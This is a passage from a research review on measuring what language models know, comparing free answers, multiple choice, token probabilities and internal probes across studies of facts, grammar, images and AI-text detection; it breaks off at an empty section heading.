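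The hint might fail here partly because some questions require calculation, and knowing the first digit of a product does little to help someone work it out. All four models, whatever their size, failed on about 100 of the 300 questions. If most of those were multiplications, the result is little evidence about stored facts such as capitals, and it would be wrong to conclude that models never fail to produce facts they have stored.

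### Asking the model and measuring it

People in a tip-of-the-tongue state usually know it. Xia and colleagues tested whether models' tip-of-the-tongue replies likewise predicted which words the models would recognise.

How often models reported the state depended on when the researchers asked about it. In a new conversation, a model's reply could concern a different word from the intended one. One model that had correctly named "adventure" said that the word began with "e", apparently because the definition now suggested "escapade". The researchers therefore asked again in the original conversation, just after telling the model that its answer was wrong. Llama-3.1-70B had reported the state for only 10 of the 1,503 English words in new conversations, but now reported it for 78% of the words that it had failed to name and later recognised.

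The reports still carried no detectable information about which words those were. The odds of a tip-of-the-tongue report were 1.06 times as high for recognised words as for unrecognised ones (margin of error 0.75 to 1.50, where 1 means no difference). An evaluator who asked these models whether a word was on the tip of their tongue would have learned almost nothing about which words they could recognise but not produce.

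The researchers also compared several ways of predicting whether a model would fail to name a word at all. The table gives the area under the curve, where 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect.

| Signal | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| Model's stated confidence, from 0 to 100 | 0.50–0.59 |
| Probability of "Yes" when asked if it would recognise the word | 0.52–0.70 |
| Probe on the model's internal states | 0.58–0.72 |
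| Variation among the model's 20 answers | 0.73–0.81 |
| Probability that the model gives to its own answer being correct | 0.72–0.84 |
| How often the other five models failed on the same word | 0.86–0.93 |

Stated confidence was the least useful signal. Yet the best predictor used only the other models' results, so the probe may mainly have detected that some definitions are hard for every model. That is useful for catching errors but isn't evidence that a model can monitor its own memory. None of the signals reliably separated recognised from unrecognised failures either. However, there were only 18 to 41 unrecognised English words per model, so the researchers could have missed a modest difference.

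### Why recognition needs less than production

It is hard to trace how recognition and production diverge in existing models, because nobody outside the developer knows how often a fact appeared in training. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, avoided this problem by inventing facts, such as that a substance called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They trained eight open models on sentences stating these facts, and tested throughout training whether the models could name the cure and whether they could judge if a proposed cure was correct.

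The models learned to recognise correct answers before they learned to produce them, and for a time some recognised answers well while producing almost none. After further training on unrelated facts, their ability to produce answers collapsed, while their ability to recognise them declined more slowly and settled at a higher level. A model can thus learn a fact well enough to recognise it but not well enough to produce it, and whether it can produce the fact can change with the amount of training.

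Davidson and colleagues then changed the facts and trained the models on sentences that gave a new cure. The models now named the new cure, but they accepted both the old and new cures when asked about each separately. Such a model would look well informed on a four-option test that left out the old cure. Choosing the new cure would show that it had seen the new fact, but not that it could tell which fact was current.

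Damaging a model can also leave it able to recognise answers that it can no longer produce. Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Benchmark Illusion*, studied pruning, in which developers set some of a model's parameters to zero so that it costs less to run. They removed half the parameters of Qwen3-8B and retested it on questions that the full model could answer both with and without answer options. In English, the pruned model could answer 12% of these questions only when given the options. The share was 39% in Swahili and 50% in Bengali.

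The pruned model seems to have still been able to produce most of the answers it no longer ranked first. Its most probable answer was right on 37.8% of questions, down from 46.9% before pruning. But the share of questions on which at least one of ten sampled answers was right fell only from 57.0% to 56.3%. Making the wrong options look more like the right answer also had little effect on how many questions had answers that the model could still recognise but no longer produce.

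Wen and colleagues' main example is less convincing. When asked when the Azores were discovered, the full model answered "Around 1427" and the pruned model answered "the 15th century". The second answer is less precise but true, so it is a failure only if the question required a year. They add that the first token of the correct answer was still the pruned model's third most probable, but that token was presumably "Around", which doesn't show whether the model still had the date.

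Specialised training may have a similar effect. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) reports that after such training, a model's score on trivia questions without answer options fell from 65% to 44%, while its scores on two multiple-choice tests held steady. The paper treats this as evidence that the model can still recognise answers it no longer recalls. But the multiple-choice tests used different questions, so they can't show whether the model would have recognised the trivia answers it no longer gave.

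### The case against multiple choice

A model that picks the right answer from a list may not know it. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, argue that multiple choice is a worse test of knowledge than having models write their own answers. They trained a small model to pick the right option without seeing the question. On MMLU-Pro, a widely used test with ten options per question, it got 41% right, compared with 10% by chance. On a revised version of TruthfulQA, which has two options per question, it got 83%. Wrong options evidently differ from right ones in ways a model can detect without the question, perhaps because people or models wrote them to fill a list.

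This shows that a model could score well without knowledge of the subject, but not that models usually do. The small model learned to pick answers this way by training on the options. Without that training, it got 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. A model that can also see the question has less need for such clues.

The researchers therefore also compared multiple choice with free answers. They gave Qwen2.5-7B hard mathematics problems in both forms and used a program to check the free answers. They then measured agreement with the program's results on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give. Multiple-choice results scored only 0.26, mostly because the model chose the right option for problems that it couldn't solve unaided. A method they call answer matching, in which a second language model compares each free answer with the correct one, scored 0.97.

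Two tests can give similar total scores even when the model is right on different problems in each. In another version, Qwen2.5-7B saw the options one at a time and had to accept the right one and reject all the others. It scored about 50%, close to its 52% under answer matching, but agreement between the two tests on individual problems was only 0.43.

Some of the advantage of multiple choice comes from lucky guesses. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with four options, scores fell by more than 20% when Chandak and colleagues removed the options, and the best models then got 60%. Guessing on the other 40% would add about 10 percentage points. Weaker models have more questions to guess on, so they should gain more from options. That fits the results in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), where multiple choice raised scores on news questions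 by about 11 points for Gemini 3 Pro and 21 for GPT-4o mini.

Seeing the options can also help a model reach the right answer despite a mistake in its working. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) compares models' scores on 670 problems when they picked an option and when they wrote code to calculate the value. Scores were 12 to 39 points lower for the calculations, depending on the model and on how the researchers treated faulty answer keys. Models whose calculated value was far off often reached the same wrong value in the multiple-choice version and then picked the nearest option, sometimes after noting that their value wasn't listed.

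### When none of the options is right

A model that can answer a multiple-choice question should be able to detect when the right option is missing. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, removed the right option from mathematics questions and told models to abstain if no option was valid. They also told the models that a wrong choice would lose a point and abstaining would not. The models still chose a wrong option on 8.6% to 45.5% of the questions they had answered correctly every time when the right option was present. The figure was 10.2% for GPT-5 and 19.4% for Claude Sonnet 5.

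When the prompt gave the scoring rule but didn't mention that every option might be wrong, Gemini-3.0-Flash chose a wrong option on 31.2% of the questions it had solved, compared with 9.1% when the prompt did mention this. Much of the behaviour may therefore be a habit of treating one of the options as correct, even when the right answer the model has worked out isn't listed.

That explanation fits general knowledge less well, because there is often nothing to work out. On questions from many subjects, GPT-5-mini chose a wrong option on 42.2% of the questions that it had previously got right every time, compared with 12.8% in mathematics. The comparison is rough because the two sets differ in other ways, including the number of options. But if a model picks B when A is removed, its earlier choice of A may have meant only that A looked better than B. Evaluators who use forced choice to reveal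 hidden knowledge should include some questions with the correct option removed, as blank trials.

### Free answers can also mislead

Answer matching works only if a question has one correct answer and makes clear how precise that answer should be. Many multiple-choice questions meet these conditions only when the options are shown. Chandak and colleagues removed questions that needed their options from MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, which cut more than half of the total and left a set weighted towards science and mathematics. They didn't test whether a model could fool the matching model by giving a vague answer or several answers at once.

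Strict marking can hide partial knowledge. *OVO-S-Bench* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 correctly answered 55.5% of 200 questions about the layout of scenes in videos when given options, and 45.0% without them. If there were four options per question, guessing on the questions it couldn't answer would have raised 45.0% to about 59%, so the higher score need not reflect extra knowledge. But without options, the model gave partly or fully correct answers to 37% of the questions it got wrong with them. Giving half a point for partly correct answers raised the score without options to 55.0%, almost the same as the score with options, although the two tests often gave credit for different questions.

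Even when free answers are clearly right or wrong, models sometimes do better with answer options and sometimes worse. In *LongAudioSpan* (2026), five models answered questions about long recordings with and without options. Free answers were partly correct in 39% of all cases. Models were right in both forms in another 21%, wrong in both in 15%, right only with options in 19%, and right only without them in 6%. When a free answer was clearly wrong, the model still chose the right option 56% of the time. But for one question about the gist of a recording, all five models gave the right answer without options, and four of them then chose a more dramatic answer from the list.

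## Token probabilities and probes as indirect tests

Free answers and multiple-choice answers both depend on what the model writes. An evaluator who can read the model's token probabilities doesn't need a reply, and researchers have long used these probabilities to study what models know about grammar. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compared this method with asking the model directly.

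One of their pairs was "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". They showed a model both sentences, numbered 1 and 2, and asked which was better English. They also tested the model without a question, by giving it each sentence alone and calculating the probability it assigned to the whole sentence, which for most models means multiplying the probabilities of its words. The model passed this test if the grammatical sentence was more probable.

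Suppose a model gives "has" a probability of 4% after "Every child" and "have" a probability of 0.1%. It then gives "studied" a probability of 0.2% after "has" and 0.3% after "have". The grammatical sentence is (0.04 × 0.002) / (0.001 × 0.003), or about 27 times, as probable as the ungrammatical one. When asked to choose between the two sentences, the same model might pick the first option with a probability of 60% if the grammatical sentence comes first and 65% if it comes second. Averaged over both orders, it picks the grammatical sentence only 47.5% of the time, because it mostly picks the first option regardless of which sentence is there.

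### Questions that hide what a model knows

Hu and Levy tested six models, all now old: three Flan-T5 models and three GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models. Besides judging grammar, the models had to predict the last word of a sentence and choose between a plausible and an implausible ending, such as an archer releasing an arrow or an interview. Reading the models' probabilities nearly always gave a better score than asking them questions. The less a question resembled ordinary next-word prediction, the more weakly a model's answers correlated with its probabilities. Hu and Levy conclude that a model that fails a question about language may still have the knowledge. They tried only three ways of asking and gave no solved examples, so better prompts might have narrowed the gap.

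Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, asked whether the gap is larger in weaker models. Psychologists see this pattern in children. Infants of six to nine months, for example, look towards an object when someone names it, long before they can say the word. Hu and Frank tested 13 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. For grammar and word prediction, they compared the models' answers to questions with the probabilities the models assigned. For two kinds of reasoning problem, they compared having the models produce an answer with a forced choice between given answers.

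The gap shrank as models grew on three of the four tasks, and on the fourth the trend was too weak to support a conclusion. The Pythia models showed almost no change with size on most tasks. The gap was also larger early in the training of one model, OLMo 7B. All of these were base models, so part of the gap may disappear with post-training.

The fourth task shows how forced choice can overestimate what a model can do. In one problem, a chair and a coat cost $13 together and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but many people say $3. Hu and Frank counted a model as correct if it gave $1.50 a higher probability than $3. On such problems, larger models gave the tempting wrong answer a much higher probability than the right one, while smaller models gave the right answer a slightly higher probability. But the smaller models gave much more probability to other, odd answers,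 so they had probably avoided the tempting answer without solving the problem.

### Larger and newer models

In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) tested 21 open models with up to 405 billion parameters on 1,048 sentence pairs, wording the question in eight ways. Models with fewer than 70 billion parameters scored higher when measured by their probabilities, but larger ones scored higher when asked, so the probabilities understated the larger models' ability.

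Models also showed different knowledge under the two methods. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the methods' agreement was only about 0.25. If a model had scored 85% on both methods with this level of agreement, nearly two thirds of the pairs it got wrong on one would be pairs it got right on the other. An evaluator who used only one method would miss some of what the model could do.

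Song and colleagues then tested whether a model's answers reflect its own probabilities. If a model had access to them, its answers should match its own probabilities better than those of a near-identical model, such as a copy trained from a different random start. They found no advantage, either for grammar or for predicting words. On the pairs on which the models disagreed, the correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25. The answers did carry information about grammar, but a similar model's answers would have predicted the probabilities about as well.

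Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs*, found the same reversal for general knowledge. They took 88,910 multiple-choice questions and turned every option into a statement, so a question about a capital city would become one sentence for each city listed. They checked which statement each of 95 open models gave the highest probability, averaged over its tokens. Small models often scored higher on this test than when they had to choose an option. Scores on the statement test rose slowly with model size, while scores for choosing an option rose steeply and were much higher in the largest models. With post-training, choosing an option overtook the statement test at smaller model sizes.

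These probabilities can mislead because they also depend on wording. A false statement about a famous city may be more probable than a true one about an obscure city. In nearly all the models, the average difference between the two most probable statements was close to zero, so small differences in phrasing could decide the result. When Bondielli and colleagues instead measured the probability of each option after the full question, scores rose with model size much as they did when the models wrote their choice. Methods that use probabilities therefore differ, and some make the same demands on a model as an ordinary question.

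The newest models judge sentences very well when asked. In *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, Tang and Qu (2026) had Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna choose the better sentence in 348 English pairs. The models agreed with the majority of human judges on 94% to 95% of the pairs, slightly more often than a panel of five people did. In Quebec French they agreed on 90% to 92%, slightly less often than such a panel. When the models instead rated each sentence separately from 1 to 5, agreement in English fell to between 81% and 90%, although equal ratings counted as a preference for the wrong sentence.

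Some of that agreement came from the models choosing the official answer. On 19 of the English pairs, the official answer lacked majority support among the human judges. For example, the judges split evenly between "James is pleasant to flee from", the official choice, and "James is apt to flee from". When the models had to choose, they departed from the official answer on only 9% to 20% of these pairs, compared with 47% for a single human judge.

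Tang and Qu did not measure these three models' probabilities, so their results can't show whether asking still understates what such models know. But they measured the probabilities of ten small open models. These models were 18.9 percentage points less accurate on pairs where Gemini's ratings went against the human majority than on other pairs that people supported. They were also 13.7 points less accurate on pairs where a single human judge disagreed with the majority, so some pairs are hard for both people and models. The larger gap for Gemini suggests that models also share weaknesses, which reading the probabilities does not remove.

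Evaluators who rely on what a model says can also overestimate it, because its token probabilities may not match what it describes. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that post-trained models can correctly describe a random distribution but fail to produce outputs in those proportions. For instance, a model might say that each side of a die comes up one time in six, yet print the same number on most rolls. On an error scale from 0 (the right proportions) to 1 (no overlap with them), three post-trained models scored 0.15 to 0.34 higher than their base versions.

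### Which test of grammar is fair?

In 2023 Dentella, Günther and Leivada asked three models whether individual sentences were grammatical. They reported low accuracy, unstable answers and a bias towards "yes". Hu and colleagues later paired sentences of the same kinds, compared their probabilities, and found knowledge that the questions had missed. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and other colleagues, 2025) points out that a model trained on text without the word "grammatical" could know the same grammar and still fail the question.

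Leivada, Günther and Dentella replied that the paired test holds models to an easier standard. People can reject a bad sentence without seeing a good one beside it. They argued that if probabilities reflect grammar, some cut-off should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

Hu and colleagues answer that no such cut-off should exist, even for a model that has learned the grammar perfectly. They treat the probability of a sentence s as a sum over the messages m that a writer might want to express, and over whether the writer follows the grammar (g = 1) or makes a mistake (g = 0):

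P(s) = Σ_m Σ_g P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m)

Suppose people write about one moon emerging 1,000 times as often as about several, and that one time in a hundred they drop the final "s" from "The moon emerges". The ungrammatical "The moon emerge" will then be about ten times as common as the grammatical "The moons emerge". GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, did assign the ungrammatical sentence a higher probability. Comparing "The moon emerge" with "The moon emerges" avoids this problem because both express the same message.

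This answers the argument about the cut-off, but not the complaint about unequal standards. A bias towards "yes" is a lax criterion, so low accuracy on single sentences doesn't prove low sensitivity. But the low accuracy shows that the models could not do something people do easily. A fair comparison would give both tests to people and models.

### A probe for grammar

A model's internal states might separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones when each is judged alone, even if its probabilities don't. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, took 50,000 ordinary sentences and damaged a copy of each by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. They trained a probe to tell the originals from the damaged copies using the model's internal state at the end of the sentence, then tested it on sentences that linguists had written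 or collected. The table shows approximate results for Llama-3.1-8B, using the area under the curve as the measure for single sentences.

| Test | Sentence probability | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| English pairs (BLiMP), correct choices | 78% | 84% |
| The same English sentences, judged singly | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| Sentences from linguistics publications (CoLA) | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| SyntaxGym, another English test | 0.53 | 0.64 |
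| Dutch pairs, correct choices | 84% | 77% |

The probe did better on every English test. The gain was largest for the single sentences from BLiMP, the kind of test Leivada and her colleagues had demanded. But an area of 0.76 is still far from a clean separation, and the probe, unlike the probability score, had been trained on examples of good and bad sentences.

Wang and colleagues asked the same models whether single sentences were grammatical, with solved examples in the prompt. The models' answers were less accurate than the probe in every case. These were again base models, which puts asking at a disadvantage compared with probing.

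### Knowledge as a ranking of answers

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, used a probe to ask whether models hold facts that their outputs don't show. They define knowledge of a fact as the ability to rank correct answers above incorrect ones. For a question q, let Ω be all the pairs that combine one correct answer a with one plausible but incorrect answer b, and let S(q, a) be a score for how good the answer looks. Then

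K(q) = (1 / |Ω|) × Σ_(a, b) [S(q, a) > S(q, b)]

The bracket is 1 if the correct answer has the higher score and 0 otherwise, so K is the share of pairs in the right order. When K is 1, the model counts as knowing the fact perfectly. (The full definition averages K over different wordings of the question, but the experiment used only one.)

K is defined the same way for any score. Gekhman and colleagues used three external scores: the probability that the model writes the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model calls the answer correct when asked. Their internal score came from a probe. They say a model has hidden knowledge if the internal score gives a clearly higher K than any external score.

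One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine also called the B58. The table shows three of the scores for Gemma-2-9B's answers.

| Answer | Probability of writing it | Probability of calling it correct | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (correct) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (correct) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
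| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Two correct and four incorrect answers make eight pairs. When answers are scored by the model's probability of writing them, "Volvo" scores higher than every wrong answer except "BMW", and "Volvo Buses" scores higher than none, so K is 3/8. The probe scores the correct answer higher in all eight pairs, so K is 1. But K ignores how far apart the scores are, and the probe scores "Volvo" only slightly above "BMW Group". The probe also gives every answer less than a 50% chance of being correct, so a 50% cut-off would reject them all. Like forced choice, K measures how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones without needing a criterion.

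In the full experiment, Gekhman and colleagues tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and had another model mark them. The probe gave a higher K than the best external score for every model and topic. On average it was 40% higher, as when K rises from 0.50 to 0.70. The difference was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama.

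Asking a model whether a given answer was correct always gave the best external score, and for Llama it revealed much of what the other two external scores had missed. Someone who can suggest the answer can therefore elicit some knowledge that a model doesn't produce on its own. The study tried only a few prompts. Giving the model solved examples or having it write out its reasoning might have raised the external scores further, in which case the 40% figure would be too high.

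### Correct answers that the model never wrote

On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. If the model had not written the correct answer, Gekhman and colleagues added it to the list by hand. On 9% of all questions, the probe ranked this added answer above every wrong one. The researchers describe this as perfect knowledge that the model practically never expresses.

The probe may have favoured the answers added by hand partly because of how they were written. It was trained on correct answers that exactly matched the name in the database and incorrect answers that the model had sampled at a high temperature, which may have looked less tidy. The answers added by hand came from the same database. To check, an evaluator could add a wrong answer that the model had never given, using a name from the database such as another author's, and count how often the probe ranked it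 first.

The appearance of the added answers can't explain the whole result, because the probe also helped when it was used to select only among answers the model had written. The models' ordinary answers were right 21.2% of the time. Choosing the most probable of the 1,000 samples raised this to 22.3%, and choosing the one the probe scored highest raised it to 23.7%. When the correct answer was added to the list, the probe's top-scored answer was right 32.0% of the time, but adding the correct answer requires already knowing it. The probe therefore brought out 2.5 percentage points of extra ability by the elicitation standard, and most of the hidden knowledge counts only by the decoding standard.

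### What else could the probe have learned?

A probe may have learned the task from its labelled examples. The main control is to test it on material its training can't have taught it. Gekhman and colleagues removed every test question from the training set, along with related facts that could give away an answer. A probe trained on 2,000 other questions can't have learned who married a particular person in the test set, so this information must come from the model.

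This control works well for specific facts, but it does not stop a probe from learning general signs of a good answer, such as a familiar name or a tidy format. Training the same probe on randomly assigned labels would show how easily it can fit anything, but not whether it relies on these signs.

Wang and colleagues had stronger evidence on grammar. Their probe was trained only on crudely corrupted sentences, yet it recognised subtler errors such as "The cats licked itself". A probe trained on English also did better than sentence probabilities on most tests in six other languages, though not on Dutch pairs. The probe was worse than probabilities at telling plausible sentences, such as one about an actor winning an award, from grammatical but implausible ones, such as one about an actor winning a battle. If it had merely learned to detect odd sentences, it should have done well there too.

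A probe's result can also depend on the researcher's choice of prompts. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, examined probes meant to detect whether a model recognises an evaluation. Researchers train these probes by comparing prompts that announce an evaluation with prompts that don't. The choice of model explained only a small share of the differences in score, and most of the rest came from how particular models responded to particular prompts. The form of the text alone reproduced a substantial part of each published score. A careful evaluator would therefore use several prompts and subtract from the probe's score whatever a classifier can achieve using only the text.

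A probe can also score well by detecting only whether a question is easy. Suppose it gives every answer to an easy question 0.9 and every answer to a hard one 0.1. If 90% of answers to easy questions are right and 10% of answers to hard ones are, its area under the curve is 0.90, even though it can't tell a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. This is a real danger, since Xia and colleagues found that other models' failures predicted a model's failures better than a probe did.

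Ranking answers to the same question solves this problem, because the difficulty is the same for all of them. The imaginary probe would score them all equally, and ties don't count, so its K would be 0. Gekhman and colleagues also trained their probe mainly on questions that the model could answer, with one right and one wrong answer to each, so that it would not just learn to detect whether the model knew the answer. Some answers may still score higher than others for reasons unrelated to the question. For instance, a famous author's name might score highly for any book. They reduced this risk by choosing topics with many possible answers.

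### Does the model use the information?

A probe may detect information that has no influence on what the model writes. Wang and colleagues found that a probe could detect some information about grammar even from a random 0.01% of the model's internal values. When information is spread that widely, finding it in one place is weak evidence that the model uses it there.

The usual control is to change the internal state along the direction the probe found and see whether the output changes, as Kumaran and colleagues did with Gemma's confidence. If the right answer became more probable and unrelated answers did not, that would be good evidence that the model can use the information. Gekhman and colleagues only read the states. When their probe picked an answer, a separate program, not the model, was using the information. In the Volvo example, Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76% although the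 probe could identify the right answer, so whatever the probe found had little effect on what Gemma was likely to write. It might still have affected Gemma's judgement when the researchers proposed "Volvo Buses" as an answer.

### Models that outsiders cannot measure

Outside researchers can't run these tests on a model if its developer shares only its replies. In 2023, OpenAI stopped letting users look up the probability of any token they chose in gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, two days before Hu and Levy's paper was accepted. To use probes, researchers need the model's internal states, which they can usually get only if they have the whole model.

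Repeated sampling can estimate some of the missing probabilities. If a model gives an answer half the time, 1,000 runs will usually measure that rate to within about 3 percentage points. The method is impractical for rare outputs. In the example at the start of this section, the model would continue "Every child" with "has studied" about once in 12,500 attempts and with "have studied" about once in 333,000. Asking the model many times whether a proposed answer is correct works better, because both replies are common. In Gekhman and colleagues' study, this was the most informative external score.

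Sampling can't replace a probe, so outsiders have to study open models and hope that closed ones are similar. That is risky, because even models of nearly the same size can differ as much as Llama (14%) and Gemma (57%). Calderon and colleagues' behavioural tests, which use only a model's replies, suggest that much larger models also store facts they fail to recall. But measuring how much more a probe would find in GPT-5 than its answers reveal requires the access a developer has.

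## Where information is lost between the internal state and the answer

Models that accept pictures are the closest counterpart of a blindsight patient. They have two main parts. An image encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers, and a language model processes these lists together with the question. Researchers can find out where a detail of the picture is lost by checking whether it is still present after each part.

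### Pictures that register without changing the answer

In *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, Zhang (2026) blurred the part of each picture that the question was about and measured how much the models' next-token probabilities changed. The main test used 83 cases in which the blur had hardly affected one model, Qwen3-VL-8B. For each of six models, a probe on the image encoder could tell the blurred pictures from the clean ones with 72% to 79% accuracy, but the model's most probable answer token changed in only 2% to 11% of the cases.

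The 2% figure is for Qwen3-VL-8B, and the way Zhang chose the cases left little room for its answers to change more often. The other five models, whose answers changed in 6% to 11% of cases, are better evidence. Zhang also subtracts the rate of changed answers from the probe's accuracy and reports a gap of 0.66 to 0.71. This gap is smaller than it looks, because it would be 0.5 even if the encoder had registered nothing. A probe that guessed would score 50%, and a model that ignored the picture would never change its answer.

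The probe detected only that something was blurred, not what the picture had shown there. A model may also be right to keep its answer when part of the picture is blurred. On a test about which objects are in a picture, Qwen3-VL-8B got about 90% right on the fifth of questions where blurring mattered least and 100% on the fifth where it mattered most. On another test, it got 85% right where blurring mattered least and 75% where it mattered most. The clearest failures are a few cases in which three models denied an object in plain view or misread a colour with more than 99% confidence, and blurring the relevant area made almost no difference.

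Probing for the answer itself is more informative. In *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-VL-8B about diagrams of five labelled shapes joined by arrows. The model named an arrow's colour correctly 81% of the time. But it got an arrow's direction right only 53.9% of the time, and whether a chain of arrows connected two shapes 55.9% of the time. Guessing would give 50% on either of these last two questions. Probes could read both the direction of arrows and the presence of chains from the model's internal states, although the signal for chains was barely above chance.

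In early tests, some of these probes scored almost perfectly by reading a colour from one patch of the picture without finding the shape in question. Yoshida and colleagues fixed this by adding blank trials, which were diagrams without that shape. Their summary scores still use the score from the best position in each layer, which can make a weak signal look stronger. When they corrupted the states where the probes did best, this affected the model's answers for some properties but not all, so the model may not have been using everything the probes could read.

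### How far a missing picture gets

*To See or To Please* uses blank images to test separate steps leading to a model's answer. It checks whether blanking the picture makes statements such as "The image is completely black" more probable, whether it changes the token probabilities in the model's answer, and what the model writes. The table covers 9,000 model-question pairs.

| Effect of blanking the picture | Share |
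|---|---|
| Saying that it is blank becomes little or no more probable | 5.6% |
| Saying so becomes more probable, but the answer's probabilities barely move | 18.6% |
| Both change, but the model makes up an answer | 28.1% |
| Both change, and the model declines or says that the picture is blank | 47.8% |

Pixtral-12B made up or otherwise committed to an answer in 72% of its cases. When the picture was blanked, the statement whose probability rose most typically became about 23 times as probable per token. The information had therefore reached the output probabilities, but another answer was still more probable. This looks more like a strict criterion for reporting a blank picture than a failure to detect one. Readers found no sign of the blank picture in 80% of the made-up answers.

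Within the same generation, larger models did worse. The share of made-up answers was 25.5% for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL and 40.1% for the 72-billion-parameter version, and it rose similarly between two Llama models. The newer Qwen3-VL models declined to answer or pointed out the blank picture in 93% to 98% of cases. The researchers credit newer post-training, but the generations also differ in other ways. They also warn that the models may not use the signal that allowed probes to detect a blank picture.

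Sometimes a model answers poorly because its internal state lacks the information it needs. Singh, He and Linzen (2026), in *A Failure of Imagination*, gave models a short program that would draw rectangles and trapeziums and asked how many of each there were. Models trained on pictures did well when they saw the finished drawing. When they saw only the program, they did no better than the text-only models they came from, and probes found no more visual structure in their internal states, so they had not formed an image and then failed to report it. Their answers improved when they were trained to reproduce, from the program alone, the internal states that the drawing would have caused.

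### Dangers that models mention only when asked

A model can also leave something out because its task didn't call for it. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, gave four models 64 written radiology cases. Each described a lung nodule and an unrelated emergency, such as air trapped in the chest under pressure. When asked for all significant findings, the models mentioned the emergency almost every time. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o mentioned the emergency in 8% of cases and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%, with the other two models in between. When told to report only the nodule, none of the models mentioned the emergency in any case.

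Shin then borrowed from experiments on inattentional blindness and pasted a star or a faint disc onto chest images. GPT-4o never mentioned the star when asked to count ribs, but nearly always did when asked to describe everything it saw. Shin counted an omission only if the same model had reported the same thing when asked an open-ended question, so an inability to detect it can't explain the result.

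One objection is that the models were simply following instructions, as they surely were when the prompt told them to mention nothing else. Shin replies that people who miss the gorilla are also following an instruction, to count the passes. But those people say afterwards that they noticed nothing. Shin's measure compares answers from separate runs, so it can't show whether a model had detected the star while counting ribs. In practice, an evaluator may not need to know, because in a test with 24 cases, a second, open-ended review of the same material recovered every finding that the first answer had left out.

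### Judgments below chance

A model that needed strong evidence before mentioning anything would produce many of these gaps. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, found errors that such caution can't explain. In a pilot, four models judged whether a person or an AI had written short German chat messages. Two of the models had written some of the messages. Claude Opus 4.6 recognised at most 14% of its own messages as AI. But its confidence ratings separated AI messages from human ones with an area under the curve of 0.69 to 0.90, depending on the prompt, so it could partly tell them apart and was reluctant to answer "AI". The smaller GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.20 to 0.34, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing, because it tended to rate the human messages as more AI-like than the AI ones.

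Caution can't push this score below 0.5, because changing the criterion shifts the model's preference for answering "AI" by the same amount for every text. Suppose that preference is −2 for an AI message and −1 for a human one, and the model answers "AI" when it is above zero. The model calls both messages human, which could look like mere caution. If we add 1.5 to both preferences, they become −0.5 for the AI message and 0.5 for the human one, and the model gets both wrong. No amount added to both will make the AI message score higher than the human one. A sensitivity below zero therefore means that something typical of human texts is counting as evidence for AI.

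The main study compared six open base models, each with 4 to 12 billion parameters, to their post-trained versions. The models judged whether chat messages, newspaper articles and textbook summaries were written by AI or by humans. Laubrock calculated sensitivity (d') from the relative probabilities of the answers "AI" and "human" rather than from the printed answer, which in most conditions was the same for nearly every text. Probes of the models' internal states separated AI text from human text well, with a median d' of 1.35 for the chat messages and higher medians for the other texts. The d' values for the models' answers were mostly near zero, and many were negative. For the chat messages, post-trained Gemma 3 12B had a d' of −0.81, which means it would rate an AI message as more AI-like than a human message only about 28% of the time.

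The models' internal states contained clues to who wrote a text, but the probes learned how to interpret those clues from labelled examples. Laubrock's description of the models as representing who wrote a text and misreading what they represent therefore overstates what they represent. A classifier that used only word frequencies reached a d' of 1.73 on the chat messages, higher than the typical probe, so the information was available from the wording alone. Features that marked AI writing in one collection could also mark human writing in another. In the Gemma models, a probe trained on the newspaper articles had a d' of about −0.46 on the chat messages.

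Most of the post-trained models seem to have used the wrong rule. They treated long words, nouns and hard-to-read sentences as signs of AI, but the AI messages in this collection imitated a private group chat and used plainer language than the students' messages. Laubrock suggests that the models may have learned an outdated stereotype of AI writing. If so, they could use the right features and still be wrong, and removing their bias against answering "AI" would not help.

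### What post-training changed

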